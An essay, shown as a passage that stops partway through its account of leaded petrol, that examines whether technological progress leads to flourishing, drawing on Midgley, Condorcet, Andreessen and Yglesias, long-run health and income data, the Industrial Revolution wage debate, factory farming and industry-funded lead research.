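# Does technological progress lead to a flourishing future? Leaded petrol, CFCs, nuclear weapons and the bet on AI

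## The claim that technology leads to a good future

Thomas Midgley (1889–1944), an American engineer, played a leading part in developing two products that governments later banned from common use: leaded petrol and chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used to cool refrigerators. His colleagues honoured him for the work with the Priestley Medal, a high award in American chemistry, in 1941. Charles Kettering, in his *Biographical Memoir of Thomas Midgley, Jr*, put the discovery of antiknock agents for petrol, chiefly tetraethyl lead, first among Midgley's four "outstanding advances". Edelmann (2016), in *The life and legacy of Thomas Midgley Jr*, judged that tetraethyl lead and the refrigerant Freon 12 had "fatal impacts" on the Earth's atmosphere. That experts could be so wrong about two celebrated inventions raises the question of how far anyone should trust invention in general to lead to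 a good future.

AI has given this old question practical importance. Advanced AI here means AI that can do most intellectual work, including research, at least as well as skilled people. Many people expect it to bring abundance, with goods, energy, medical care and expert work so cheap that scarcity of them no longer limits most lives. Their usual reason is that technology has made life better so far. Writers call this outlook techno-optimism, a term that began to appear after the Second World War, according to The Conversation's *What is techno-optimism*.

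*Technological progress* means growth in what people can make and do, whether or not the results are good. Even a deadlier nerve gas counts, because if only good inventions did, progress would be good by definition and there would be nothing to investigate. *Flourishing* means lives going well for those who live them, in health, freedom, relationships and experience as well as income. If a town's wages double while its children fall ill, it has had progress, but its people may or may not be flourishing.

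### Four claims that sound alike

Someone who says that technology leads to a good future may mean any of these:

- *The guarantee:* technological progress always leads to flourishing.
- *The balance claim:* technological progress so far has done more good than harm.
- *The forecast:* the next technology will probably be good.
- *The correction claim:* technological progress is good when societies correct its harms.

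The guarantee is the easiest to test. Because it covers every case, one invention that did more harm than good is enough to refute it, and no number of good inventions could confirm it. Its defenders can reply that things will turn out well in the end, but no evidence could count against that reply unless it includes a date, so it is sensible to ask for one.

Testing the balance claim means adding up a technology's benefits and harms, and some are easy to leave out. A *side effect* (economists call it an externality) is a harm or benefit to people who neither make nor buy the technology, so a tally of sales and profits will miss it. The *counterfactual* is what would have happened without the technology, including what people would have used instead. The *net effect* is benefits minus harms, both measured against the counterfactual.

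Whether a technology appears to do more good than harm can depend on what we assume would have happened without it. Suppose a hypothetical pesticide prevents 100 deaths from hunger a year and fatally poisons 30 bystanders. It saves a net 70 lives a year compared with using no pesticide. But if farmers would otherwise have used an older product that prevents 80 deaths and causes 5, for a net gain of 75, the new pesticide leaves the world 5 lives a year worse off.

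One bad case usually does little to weaken the balance claim. If 99 inventions each have a net effect of +10 on some scale of wellbeing and one has a net effect of −200, the guarantee is false, but the total is still +790. The bad invention would have to do more than 990 units of harm, outweighing the other 99 combined, to make the total negative. Anyone who cites leaded petrol against the balance claim therefore needs to estimate how large its net harm was. Likewise, a positive total doesn't show that the guarantee is true.

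The forecast is a claim about odds, which depend on the choice of *reference class*, the set of past cases used to estimate the odds for a new one. More than one class is always possible. A new drug looks much more promising when compared with drugs that doctors prescribe than with compounds that chemists once had hopes for. A high share of good outcomes would support the forecast if someone chose the class before looking at the outcomes and the class resembles the new case in the ways that matter.

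Memory is a poor guide to the share of technologies that succeed. *How to Think about Progress* (Agar, Whatley and Weijers, 2024) argues that people remember the technologies that worked and forget the promises that came to nothing, such as the expectation among cancer researchers in the early 1970s that new chemotherapies would defeat the disease within five years. It calls the resulting habit of mind "horizon bias", the belief that whatever people can imagine technology achieving must be close at hand. This weakens the claim that technology leads to a good future, but only to a limited extent. Most of the forgotten cases are disappointments, which lower the benefit one should expect from the next invention without making it more likely to do harm.

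A technology can be probably good and still not be worth having. If the one bad invention among the 100 were worth −2,000 instead of −200, a random draw from the set would still be good 99 times in 100, so the forecast would still be true. But the average draw would be worth about −10. A person who only counts how often technology has turned out well will miss this, because the whole loss comes from one case.

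The correction claim is conditional on societies correcting the harms, and it is empty if that just means "things turn out well". Correction therefore has to be defined beforehand. It requires that somebody detects the harm, that somebody has the power to act, and that they act before the damage outgrows the benefit. Cases where this happened support the claim. The claim is weaker if capable institutions have known of a harm and tried to stop it, but still failed to keep the net effect positive. Correction also takes time, and some harms leave no time for it. An *existential catastrophe* is human extinction, or a permanent loss of most of what humanity's future could have been, so by definition nobody can recover from one and do better next time.

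### Condorcet's unbroken chain

Nicolas de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, set out an early version of the guarantee in *Outlines of an Historical View of the Progress of the Human Mind*, which he wrote while hiding from the revolutionary government. Crawford recounts in *How technocracy made us doubt progress* that the government meant to execute him for criticising the Constitution of 1793. He died in a prison cell, and the book came out the following year, in 1795, according to MacTutor's *Outlines of the Historical View of the Progress of the Human Mind*.

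Condorcet held that human improvement has no fixed limit, and that it may speed up or slow down but can never run backwards. (Keith Michael Baker, who translated the last chapter in *Sketch for a Historical Picture of the Progress of the Human Mind* (2004), notes that "perfectibility" is a misleading word here and that "betterment" is usually closer. Condorcet was predicting improvement without end, which is different from predicting a perfect society.)

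He argued, roughly, that science improves the useful arts, so that less land and labour can support more people. Wider schooling makes people more equal in skill and therefore in wealth, which in turn makes schooling more equal. People often act against the general welfare because they mistake their own interest, so studying morals and politics should improve conduct as physics improves machinery. Better laws should also bring each person's interest into line with everyone else's, and prosperity disposes people to benevolence and justice. He concluded that nature has joined truth, happiness and virtue by "a chain which cannot be broken".

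Condorcet's argument needs all of those links, as his treatment of population shows. He asked whether growing plenty might raise human numbers until they exceeded the means of existence, so that happiness declined. He replied that by then people would have learned to care more about the happiness of those they bring into the world than about how many they bring. On this account, material progress creates a danger that moral progress resolves, so a good future is guaranteed only if moral progress comes in time.

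Condorcet admitted that knowledge, liberty and virtue had until then appeared apart so often that people thought them incompatible, but he claimed they would become inseparable once knowledge reached a certain level in many nations at once. This claim is hard to refute, because a believer can always answer that knowledge has not reached that level yet. Condorcet also accepted that progress could go backwards if the laws of the solar system produced a natural disaster that overturned the globe or made it unfit for human life. He made no such exception for disasters people cause with their own inventions.

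Jason Crawford, an advocate of progress who founded the Roots of Progress Institute, thinks that Condorcet's view was easier to believe in 1910 than during the Terror. By 1910 slavery had ended in the West, representative government was gradually replacing monarchy, and there had been four decades of relative peace. In 1913 the industrialist Andrew Carnegie declared that war was certain to end soon. The world wars followed, with machine guns, chemical weapons and the atomic bomb, and Crawford thinks that one of the grave mistakes of the age was to assume that social progress keeps pace with material progress. The countries that went to war in 1914 included some of the best educated and most industrialized on Earth, so anyone defending Condorcet's view now has to set his threshold above the level they had reached.

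### Andreessen's manifesto

*The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), by Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who co-founded the early web browser company Netscape, is the best-known recent statement of the optimistic case. He believes that everything good comes from growth, and that growth has only three sources: population, natural resources and technology. Populations are shrinking in developed societies and resources are limited, so he concludes that technology is the only lasting source. In his view, technology and free markets reinforce each other. As prices fall, buyers have money left over, so demand rises and entrepreneurs invent new things to meet it. If intelligence and energy became cheap enough, he argues, physical goods would cost no more than pencils and everyone would have material abundance.

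Most of this is the balance claim, stated strongly and extended to the future. In places it comes close to the guarantee, as when Andreessen writes that more technology can solve any material problem, whether nature or technology created it. Yet he also says that he is not a utopian. Near the end he quotes the physicist David Deutsch to the effect that the future is open and people are responsible for what it holds, which is hard to reconcile with a guarantee.

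Andreessen calls techno-optimism a "material philosophy" and says that abundance gives people room to choose how to live. That is plausible, but room to choose does not ensure that their lives go well. He also cites the economist William Nordhaus for the finding that creators of a technology capture only about 2% of its economic value, and infers that innovation is philanthropic by a ratio of about 50 to 1. But that figure covers only how the benefits are divided and leaves out the harms, such as those to bystanders who breathe exhaust.

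Andreessen's argument about AI has the same gap. He writes that slowing AI will cause deaths, and that deaths which an unbuilt AI would have prevented are "a form of murder". Those deaths should be counted, but working out the net effect also requires counting the deaths that AI might cause. Andreessen lists "existential risk" as one of the names for what he believes is a campaign that has demoralised society for sixty years.

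### The techno-optimist's fallacy

Before the manifesto appeared, the journalist Matthew Yglesias had repeatedly started and abandoned an attack on this style of argument because he suspected that nobody really held the view, but reading Andreessen changed his mind. In his newsletter, Slow Boring, he describes "the techno-optimist's fallacy" as starting from the truth that technological progress has on net been enormously good for people, and inferring that each instance is good. The inference fails because a sum can be positive while some of its terms are negative, as with the 100 inventions above.

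Yglesias fully accepts that technology has been good on balance. His counterexamples are meant to show that this doesn't settle whether a particular technology is good. Producers of the opioid fentanyl have become much better at making and distributing it over the past ten years, and he doubts that any optimist in San Francisco is pleased about that. Learning to dry herbs was good, and so were matches, but cigarettes were not. Ships that could cross an ocean were terrible for the indigenous peoples of the Americas, which also shows that a technology's net effect on its owners can differ from its net effect on everybody.

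Andreessen commits the fallacy when he discusses AI's harms, because there he relies on technology's general record. He does give specific benefits of AI, such as new cures and fewer car crashes. Yglesias therefore goes a little too far when he accuses Andreessen of using general feeling in favour of progress to support one specific project, a race to build superintelligence (AI that far exceeds the best humans at almost all intellectual work), without arguing the specifics.

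A reader commenting under the essay replied that techno-optimists do not think every invention is good, but think it a bad idea to let activists and officials decide which inventions may go ahead. Much in the manifesto supports this reading. Andreessen borrows the economist Friedrich Hayek's argument that knowledge of supply and demand lies with people close to the buyer and never reaches a central planner, and he blames excessive precaution for holding back nuclear power. Yglesias agrees about nuclear power, but denies that the right amount of regulation is therefore zero. He thinks activists in the 1970s helped to load nuclear power with so much regulation that it stopped being economical, and that pollution and carbon emissions would otherwise have been drastically lower.

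The reply clears optimists of the fallacy, but it shifts the question from whether a technology is good to who should correct it when it isn't. Hayek's argument is weakest on that second question. Prices reflect what buyers and sellers know and care about, but side effects fall on other people, so a price can fail to reflect a harm for decades while the harm builds up. Distrust of regulators may still be right if they do worse than the alternatives, but showing that they do requires evidence about who noticed past harms, who acted on them and how long it took.

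### What a careful optimist can say

In 2022 the philosopher John Danaher published a systematic analysis of techno-optimism, which he defines as the stance that technology plays a key role in ensuring that good prevails over bad. He finds the strong forms difficult to justify, and defends a modest one that rests on human agency. Roughly, technology can help bring about a good future if people use their power to direct it, but nothing in the technology itself ensures that they will. Freethink's *How to be a techno-optimist*, which presented Danaher's analysis to general readers, also describes how people get excited about each new phone or car and then talk gloomily about "technology" as a whole, a habit that mirrors Yglesias's fallacy.

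A reply in the same journal objected to the definition. Someone who firmly believes that technology will make the world much better is surely an optimist, even if she has never considered whether good outweighs bad in the world overall. Whether to welcome a technology depends on how likely each possible outcome is and how good or bad it would be. The reply's example is a technology with an 80% chance of improving life and a 20% chance of causing human extinction. Someone who believed those odds would think the technology will probably be good, but calling her an optimist about it would be a cynical joke.

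Danaher's modest position is compatible with this correction, and together they give what is probably the strongest defensible version of techno-optimism. Technology can make lives go much better, and people have good reason to welcome a particular technology when they can steer it well enough that its possible outcomes, weighted by their probability, are better than doing without it. This adds a condition about risk to the correction claim. Even many inventions as harmful as Midgley's would not refute it, provided that people could find the harm and stop it without intolerable losses. It would be seriously weakened if harms regularly came to light too late, or if those who profited from them could usually block a remedy. If a technology could cause an existential catastrophe, people have to steer it successfully the first time.

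## Measuring whether technology has made life better

People who test the balance claim usually start with the benefits, looking at life expectancy, child mortality and extreme poverty. Researchers have traced all three back to about 1800, and all three have improved enormously. How much of the improvement counts in technology's favour depends on the years compared, the measures used, the people included and what else was changing at the same time.

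### The long series

Global life expectancy rose from 32 years in 1900 to 73 in 2023, according to Our World in Data's *Life expectancy*. Global Issues' *Global life expectancy bounces back to near pre-pandemic levels, WHO says* (2026) reports the World Health Organization's latest estimate of 73.3 years for 2023, almost back to the 73.4 of 2019, before COVID-19. Healthy life expectancy, the number of years people live in good health, was 62.8, so the average person can expect about ten years of poor health.

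Statisticians calculate life expectancy by taking the death rates at every age in a single year and working out how long a newborn would live, on average, if those rates never changed. Deaths in childhood lower this average sharply, so a low figure doesn't mean that most adults died young. In a hypothetical village where half the children die at 2 and everyone else dies at 62, life expectancy is 32. Much of the historical rise comes from fewer children dying, although life expectancy has also risen for people of every age.

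Life expectancy estimates from 1950 onwards rest on censuses, registers and surveys that the United Nations compiles. The main source for earlier regional and global figures is Riley (2005), *Estimates of Regional and Global Life Expectancy, 1800–2001*, which combines country studies from more than 700 sources. Riley's book *Rising life expectancy* gives a global figure of about 30 years for 1800. Our World in Data considers the country estimates for 1800 so uncertain that its map shows only that they fell below 40. Even if the true global figure for 1800 were 40, life expectancy would still have risen by 33 years since then, instead of 43.

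Child mortality has fallen even more steeply. In 2023, 37 of every 1,000 newborns died before the age of five, down from 77 in 2000, according to *Levels & Trends in Child Mortality* (2025) by UN IGME, the UN group that estimates these rates. The 2026 edition estimates 4.9 million such deaths in 2024. The rate in sub-Saharan Africa is still nearly 14 times that of Europe and Northern America, according to WHO's *Child mortality (under 5 years)*. UNICEF's *Progress in reducing child deaths slows* (2026) reports that the decline has slowed by more than 60% since 2015.

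Even modern data on child mortality are sparse for the countries with the highest rates. The 20 countries with the highest rates account for 44% of under-five deaths but only 11% of the data points since 1990, according to UNICEF (2026). For 1800 to 1950, Our World in Data uses a compilation by Gapminder, a Swedish foundation. The old records often covered only deaths before the first birthday, so Gapminder estimated deaths before the fifth from a statistical relationship between the two rates. Our World in Data (2018) concludes, with substantial uncertainty, that more than a third of children died before age five in 1800.

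For earlier centuries, researchers depend on parish registers and skeletons. Our World in Data's *Mortality in the past* (2019) finds that about half of all children died before adulthood in almost every society studied, compared with a quarter in 1950 and 4% now. The historical death rates are probably too low, because registers often omitted dead infants and small bones decay quickly. Birth rates provide a separate check. Couples commonly had more than four children, so the population would have more than doubled every generation if most had survived to become parents, but it grew by about 0.04% a year between 10,000 BCE and 1700.

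If 4.9 million deaths correspond to a rate of 37 per 1,000, about 130 million children are born each year. At the child mortality rate in 1800, at least 43 million of them would die before turning five, roughly 38 million more than die now. This difference is not an exact count of lives saved, because parents have fewer children when more survive.

The poverty series is much less reliable. The World Bank sets the extreme poverty line at $3 a day, adjusted for differences in prices between countries. By that measure, about 10% of the world's people, some 800 million, were extremely poor in 2025, compared with more than 40% in 1990. In 2025 the Bank raised the line from $2.15 to $3, and its count for 2022 rose from about 713 million to 838 million, though nobody had become poorer.

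Few countries have household surveys from before the 1980s, so historians have to reconstruct earlier poverty. Bourguignon and Morrisson (2002), in *Inequality among World Citizens*, combined estimates of national income with assumptions about how people shared it, and concluded that 84% of people were extremely poor in 1820. Michail Moatsos (2021) instead priced a basket of basic needs and arrived at about 76%. Sullivan and Hickel (2023), in *Capitalism and Extreme Poverty*, dispute the whole picture. They argue that unskilled labourers in most regions could normally support a family above the poverty line, and that severe poverty spread when colonial rule and other upheavals disrupted their livelihoods. The fall since 1990 survives this objection, but the starting level in 1820 may not. (The Consilience Project, which publishes essays on technology and society, has broader doubts about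 series of this kind.)

### Choosing the period

Comparisons that start in 1800 leave out farming, probably the most important technology people had adopted by then. In *The Worst Mistake in the History of the Human Race*, Jared Diamond (1987) described skeletons from Dickson Mounds in Illinois, where people took up intensive maize farming around 1150. The farmers had nearly 50% more enamel defects, a sign of malnutrition, than the hunter-gatherers before them, and four times as much bone damage from anaemia. Estimated life expectancy at birth fell from 26 years to 19. Marciniak and colleagues (2022) compared the heights of 167 prehistoric Europeans, measured from their skeletons, with the heights their DNA predicted, and found that early farmers were about 4 centimetres shorter than expected.

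Skeletal evidence can be misleading, however. A person has to survive an illness for some time before it marks the skeleton, so a cemetery full of damaged bones may belong to a population that was better at surviving. James Wood and colleagues named this problem "the osteological paradox" in 1992. Child mortality also gives a less gloomy picture of farming than Dickson Mounds does. In the studies that Our World in Data reviews, hunter-gatherers lost 49% of their children, about the same as later farming societies. Most of those hunter-gatherers lived in modern times, so they may differ from the people who first took up farming.

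On this evidence, farming fed many more people for thousands of years without making their children any safer, and it may have made their health worse. Someone who thinks a larger population is itself a benefit could still count farming as a success from the beginning, but individual lives did not clearly get better until the nineteenth century.

British workers had a shorter wait to benefit from the Industrial Revolution. In 1845 Friedrich Engels accused industrialists of growing rich on the misery of wage earners, and Allen (2009) concluded in *Engels’ pause* that he was largely right about wages. Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker rose by 46% while real wages (wages adjusted for prices) rose by only 12%. From 1840 to 1900, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%. These figures imply that over the 120 years output per worker grew by about 177% and real wages by about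 150%. A sceptic in 1840 therefore had good evidence that machines did little for workers, although by 1900 the same series supported the opposite view.

Allen explains the delay with a model of growth in which savings come out of profits. New machines increased the demand for capital, and the profit rate rose from about 10% in the late eighteenth century to over 20% in the middle of the nineteenth. Owners reinvested much of their profits. Once the stock of capital had caught up with what the new technology required, wages grew in line with output. In Allen's account, the inequality was part of how growth worked, because profits paid for the investment that later raised wages.

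Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, thinks the pause was much milder. He recalculates Allen's 46% as 39%. Estimates of the wage gain between 1780 and 1840 vary far more, from 12% to 46.5%, depending on which records of pay and prices historians use. Crafts sees no good reason to prefer the highest ones. Using Allen's wage series with newer output data, he finds that output per worker rose 43.9% between 1770 and 1840, while workers' purchasing power rose 27.1%.

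Their larger disagreement is about who received the gains. Allen found that labour's share of national income fell from about 56% in 1800 to 44% in 1860, whereas Crafts finds that it rose slightly, to 60%. They differ because they adjust wages by different prices. Dividing wages by the prices of what workers bought shows how well workers lived, but labour's share should be calculated using the prices of what the country produced, which fell faster because cotton cloth and other manufactures were becoming cheaper. Crafts concludes that profits grew mainly at the expense of landowners.

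He also asks what would have happened to wages without the new technology. The population grew by 1.13% a year between 1770 and 1820, more than twice the rate the older economy could support without wages falling. Going by the earlier relationship between population and pay, real wages should have dropped by about 25%, but they rose by 11.6%. So technology may have done a lot for workers even during the pause.

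It did not do so for all of them. Handloom weavers' weekly earnings rose from 75 pence in 1770 to 276 pence in 1805, because mechanised spinning gave them plenty of cheap yarn. Then power looms spread, and by 1830 the weavers were earning 75 pence again. Their numbers fell from 240,000 in 1820 to 43,000 in 1850. A man who started weaving at 20 in 1805 had lost almost three-quarters of his weekly pay by the age of 45, and average wages rose too late to help him much.

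### Choosing the measure

Higher wages matter for flourishing only if they make people's lives better. In *Does Economic Growth Improve the Human Lot?* (1974), Richard Easterlin reported that richer people within a country tend to be happier than poorer ones, yet average happiness in the United States had not clearly risen with income since the 1940s, a pattern now called the Easterlin paradox. He suggested that people judge their income against what others have, so a rise that everyone shares leaves them feeling no better off. If he is right, much of the growth in income since 1800 has added little to flourishing, at least once people had enough to stay healthy.

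Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers (2008), in *Economic Growth and Subjective Well-Being*, used surveys from many more countries and found no paradox. People in richer countries reported better lives, and the relationship between income and wellbeing was about as strong between countries as within them. In both cases, wellbeing rose by roughly 0.35 standard deviations for each one-unit increase in the natural logarithm of income. Every doubling of income therefore adds about 0.35 × 0.69 = 0.24 standard deviations, so going from $1,000 to $2,000 a year adds as much to wellbeing as going from $50,000 to $100,000.

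That also helps to explain why the argument has lasted so long. An economy that grows by 2% a year takes 35 years to double, and a gain of 0.24 standard deviations over that time is easy to miss if survey questions change or something else makes people unhappy. Stevenson and Wolfers acknowledged that Americans had not become happier over several decades of growth. Easterlin and several colleagues replied in 2010 that happiness follows booms and slumps in the short run, but that they found no significant relationship with growth over ten years or more.

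Researchers have also disagreed about whether money stops mattering above a certain income. In 2010 Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton reported that Americans' day-to-day emotional wellbeing stopped improving at around $75,000 a year. Matthew Killingsworth (2021) used a smartphone app to ask people at random moments how they felt, and found no plateau. The two sides reanalysed the data together, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as facilitator, in *Income and Emotional Well-Being* (2023). Among the unhappiest fifth or so, wellbeing rose with income up to about $100,000 and then levelled off. For most other people it kept rising. Kahneman and Deaton's questions measured misery well, but so many people answered near the top of the scale that the questions could hardly measure further improvement.

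The joint study refutes the common belief that more money does nothing for people who are already comfortable. But it compares richer and poorer people in one rich country, so it can't show what happens when everyone becomes richer together, which was Easterlin's question. Someone who wants to avoid that dispute can put more weight on survival, because parents benefit when their child lives, regardless of what their neighbours earn.

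### Choosing whose lives count

Eli Whitney's cotton gin of 1793 separated the fibres of short-staple cotton from its seeds. One worker could clean about 50 pounds a day with it and about one pound by hand. American output went from a few thousand bales in 1790 to about four million in 1860, and cotton cloth became cheap around the world. Over the same period the number of enslaved people in the United States rose from about 698,000 to 3.95 million. Owners and traders forced around a million of them to move from the upper South to the new cotton lands.

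Almost none of the harm of slavery shows up in the British wage series, although British mills depended heavily on slave-grown cotton. If cheap shirts raise the purchasing power of workers in Manchester, real wages in the series rise, but the suffering in Mississippi that made the shirts cheap isn't counted.

The gin was not responsible for all 3.25 million additional people in slavery, though, because the enslaved population would have grown without it, mostly through births. Between 1790 and 1860 the enslaved population multiplied by 5.7, while the free population, helped by immigration, multiplied by 8.5. The gin's main harm was probably that it made slavery far more profitable just as northern states were abolishing it. If this kept slavery going ten years longer than it would otherwise have lasted, with an average of 3 million people enslaved, it added 30 million years of enslaved life.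 No one knows the true length of the delay, but the tally should include a figure of this kind.

Industrial farming has greatly increased the number of animals people raise and kill. People now slaughter more than 80 billion land animals a year, according to the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization. Over 75 billion of them are chickens, up from roughly 7 billion in 1961. The Sentience Institute, an American research group, estimates that about three-quarters of farmed land animals live on factory farms. Breeding has also made chickens grow much faster. When Zuidhof and colleagues (2014) raised different strains on the same feed, chickens of a 1957 strain weighed 0.9 kilograms at eight weeks, while those of a 2005 strain weighed 4.2 kilograms. Rapid growth makes meat cheap but contributes to lameness and heart failure.

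Counting these animals could reverse the verdict, depending on how much weight their suffering gets. Suppose, for illustration, that modern technology has improved the lives of 8 billion people by 10 units each, for a total of 80 billion, and that 25 billion chickens are alive at any time, each with a life 5 units worse than no life at all. If a unit of a chicken's suffering counts as much as a unit of a person's, the chickens' loss is 125 billion and the balance is negative. If it counts a tenth as much, the loss is 12.5 billion and the balance is well above zero. The balance is negative at any weight above 0.64.

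A defender of industrial farming could object that most of these chickens would never have existed without it. That is a good objection if their lives are worth living, but if their lives are worse than nothing, creating more of them increases the harm. Life expectancy and income statistics can't settle this because they exclude animals.

### How much of the gain came from technology

Since 1800 people have also built sewers, founded unions, won the vote and sent their daughters to school. Our World in Data attributes the fall in child mortality to factors including nutrition, vaccines, sanitation, healthcare, housing, prosperity and mothers' education, but does not estimate how much each contributed.

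In *Power and Progress* (2023), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson deny that higher productivity automatically leads to higher wages. Chesterman notes in *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) that their history covers a thousand years, but mostly the period since the Industrial Revolution. If new machines allow 10 factory workers to make the 1,000 chairs a day that once took 100, output per worker rises tenfold. But an eleventh worker would add almost nothing, so the owner has no reason to offer higher pay to attract one. Wages tend to rise when a technology creates new tasks that make additional workers valuable, though even then workers need enough bargaining power to claim a share of the gains.

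Acemoglu and Johnson think both conditions were often missing. Better mills and farming methods raised output in medieval Europe, but lords and the Church took most of the surplus and spent some of it on cathedrals. In early industrial Britain, employers used machines to replace skilled workers and impose long hours under factory discipline. Conditions improved later in the nineteenth century, when railways and new industries created many kinds of work, unions gained legal standing, more men could vote and cities began to clean up their water. Acemoglu and Johnson therefore attribute the end of Engels' pause largely to the direction of technology and a shift in power. In Allen's model, capital accumulation is enough to end it.

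Crafts's figures are hard to reconcile with this history. He published them before the book came out, but he was responding in part to earlier work by Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, which used Allen's account as a precedent for what AI might do to workers. If labour's share of income hardly changed, early industrial wages grew slowly mainly because productivity grew slowly, and there was no large gain for owners to withhold. Crafts points out that steam power contributed almost nothing to productivity growth before 1830. His objection concerns the national average, and he agrees that machines ruined particular groups, including the handloom weavers.

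The historian Joel Mokyr puts more weight on invention itself. In *Technopessimism Is Bunk* (2013), published a decade before *Power and Progress*, he argued that technology keeps creating problems that further technology has to solve, as when coal produced London's smog. He accepted that technology alone cannot provide material progress, but thought that every other source of growth soon fades without it. Acemoglu and Johnson could accept much of that. They differ from him mainly in how far they think societies need to steer invention. A sceptic can fairly ask whether anyone knows early enough which inventions will create work and which will only replace workers.

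Researchers have tried to measure how much different causes contributed to better health. Samuel Preston (1975) compared income and life expectancy across countries and estimated that rising incomes explained only 10% to 25% of the global gain in life expectancy between the 1930s and the 1960s. People in countries at the same level of income were living longer than before, which suggests that medical knowledge and public health had improved. Shattock and colleagues (2024) used a model to estimate that vaccination had saved 154 million lives since 1974 and accounted for 40% of the fall in global infant mortality.

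Estimates of how much a technology has improved life can change a great deal. Cutler and Miller (2005), in *The Role of Public Health Improvements in Health Advances*, credited filtered and chlorinated water with nearly half of the fall in death rates in large American cities in the early twentieth century. Anderson, Charles and Rees later corrected the data, added more cities and other public health measures, and found that none of the measures had contributed substantially to the fall in total mortality.

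Nobody can divide the credit exactly, because technologies and the institutions that spread them depend on each other. Suppose a vaccine saves no one without clinics to deliver it, clinics save 10 children a year without the vaccine, and the two together save 100. Without the vaccine, 90 of those children would die, and without the clinics, all 100 would. The two contributions add up to 190 lives, though only 100 children were saved. Road safety also depended on both technology and law. The Economist's *Pessimism v progress* reports that American road deaths per billion miles fell from around 240 in the 1920s to around 12, and credits airbags and other safety features. Engineers designed these features, but laws required carmakers to install many of them.

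### What the series establish about the balance claim

The balance claim is well supported for humans, at least since the late nineteenth century. The gain in survival is far larger than any plausible error in the old figures, and it doesn't depend on how the Easterlin dispute is resolved. Technology isn't the only cause of the gain, but the balance claim requires only that people would be worse off without technology. For thousands of years, about half of all children died in societies with very different laws and customs, which is good evidence that better institutions alone would not have achieved the gain. The overall claim could still be false, however, if farmed animals matter enough morally.

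Life expectancy figures already include deaths from pollution. The rise to 73 years therefore reflects the deaths that leaded petrol and all other deadly inventions had caused by then, and subtracting those deaths again would count them twice. But the figures omit harms that don't shorten lives, such as a pollutant's damage to a child's intelligence, and the danger from a nuclear war that nearly happened.

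## Counting a hidden harm: leaded petrol

Lead from car exhausts did damage that life expectancy doesn't measure. It lowered the IQ of most American children born between the 1950s and the 1970s by a few points, too little for a parent or a doctor to notice in any one child. Because researchers can't count individual cases of this harm, they have to estimate how much lead people absorbed and the average damage from each extra unit, then multiply these by the number of people. Leaded petrol had been on sale for more than fifty years before anyone showed convincingly that ordinary amounts of lead did any damage.

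### Knock, and two cures for it

In a petrol engine, a piston squeezes a mixture of fuel and air, and a spark lights it. The flame should spread smoothly, but the rising pressure can make the unburnt part of the mixture explode before the flame arrives. Drivers hear a metallic ping, called knock, and the shocks waste power and can wreck a piston. Squeezing the mixture harder makes knock more likely, but it also makes the engine more efficient. In an idealised engine the efficiency is 1 − 1/r^0.4, where r, the compression ratio, is the volume of the mixture before squeezing divided by its volume after. At a ratio of 4, the engine turns 43% of the fuel's energy into work, and at a ratio of 8, 56%. Real engines are much less efficient, but a fuel that resists knock can still improve them a lot by allowing a higher compression ratio.

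In December 1921 Midgley and his colleagues, who worked under Kettering at General Motors, found that a few grams of tetraethyl lead in each gallon stopped the knock. In the heat of the cylinder it forms lead oxide, which interrupts the chemical reactions that set off the early explosion. The oxide would soon clog the engine, so the product could work only if the engine released the lead into the air. Refiners therefore add ethylene dibromide, which turns the oxide into compounds that leave with the exhaust, as *Lead exposure from general aviation emissions in the UK* (Mills and Peckham, 2022) explains.

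Engineers already knew that ethanol, the alcohol in drinks, also resists knock. Only two months earlier, Midgley had driven a car to an engineers' meeting on a blend containing 30% alcohol. But ethanol holds about a third less energy per litre than petrol, blends can separate if water gets in, and a useful blend needs a great deal of it. It also offered General Motors less profit, because the company could control tetraethyl lead through patents, while anybody with a still could make ethanol.

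### The dead workers and the 1925 conference

Leaded petrol went on sale in Dayton, Ohio, in February 1923, while Midgley was recovering from lead poisoning. In October 1924 workers who made the additive at the Bayway refinery in New Jersey began to hallucinate. *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline* (Angrand, Collins and colleagues, 2022) reports that five of them died and 80% of those affected had convulsions. Men also died at other plants. In response, Midgley washed his hands in the additive and breathed its vapour in front of reporters. New York City and several other places still banned sales, and the makers withdrew the product in May 1925, when the Surgeon General, the US government's chief public health doctor, called a conference in Washington.

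The deaths at Bayway showed that the concentrated liquid was dangerous to handle, but revealed little about whether the public could safely breathe diluted exhaust for decades, a question that affected far more people. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, warned the conference that lead poisoning from traffic would develop so slowly that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public or the government noticed.

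The Surgeon General appointed a committee, which examined 252 drivers and garage workers over about seven months. In January 1926 it reported that it saw no good grounds for a ban if factories and garages took precautions. The study could detect acute poisoning but was too short to detect slow damage, and it included no children. The committee warned that harm might appear after longer use and asked for further government research. Sales resumed, and the government didn't pay for the research.

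### Kehoe's threshold and Patterson's answer

Industry paid for the research instead, and Robert Kehoe, a Cincinnati toxicologist, did much of it. He was medical director of the Ethyl Corporation, which General Motors and Standard Oil had founded to sell the additive. For about forty years he argued that lead occurs naturally in soil and food, so human bodies have always contained it, and that people excrete it about as fast as they take it in. He thought poisoning began only above about 80 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood (μg/dL). Since the public's levels were well below that, he concluded that leaded petrol was safe.

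Kehoe did have evidence. Volunteers he gave lead to excreted most of it, and doctors rarely saw symptoms below his threshold. He also found lead in factory workers who never touched the additive, and in Mexican villagers who lived far from traffic. But the workers breathed the air of the same factories, and the villagers ate from pottery with a lead glaze. He compared contaminated people with others who were also contaminated, which made lead in the body look natural. And because he looked for illness, he couldn't have found a child who was healthy but slightly less able than she would have been without lead.

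Hardly anyone else was studying the effects of lead on health. Bridbord and Hanson (2009), in *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead*, recall that the lead industry was the main funder of this research and could require scientists to get approval before publishing. The great majority of relevant studies before the early 1970s favoured the industry. Even many reassuring studies are weak evidence of safety if their funder can hold back alarming ones.

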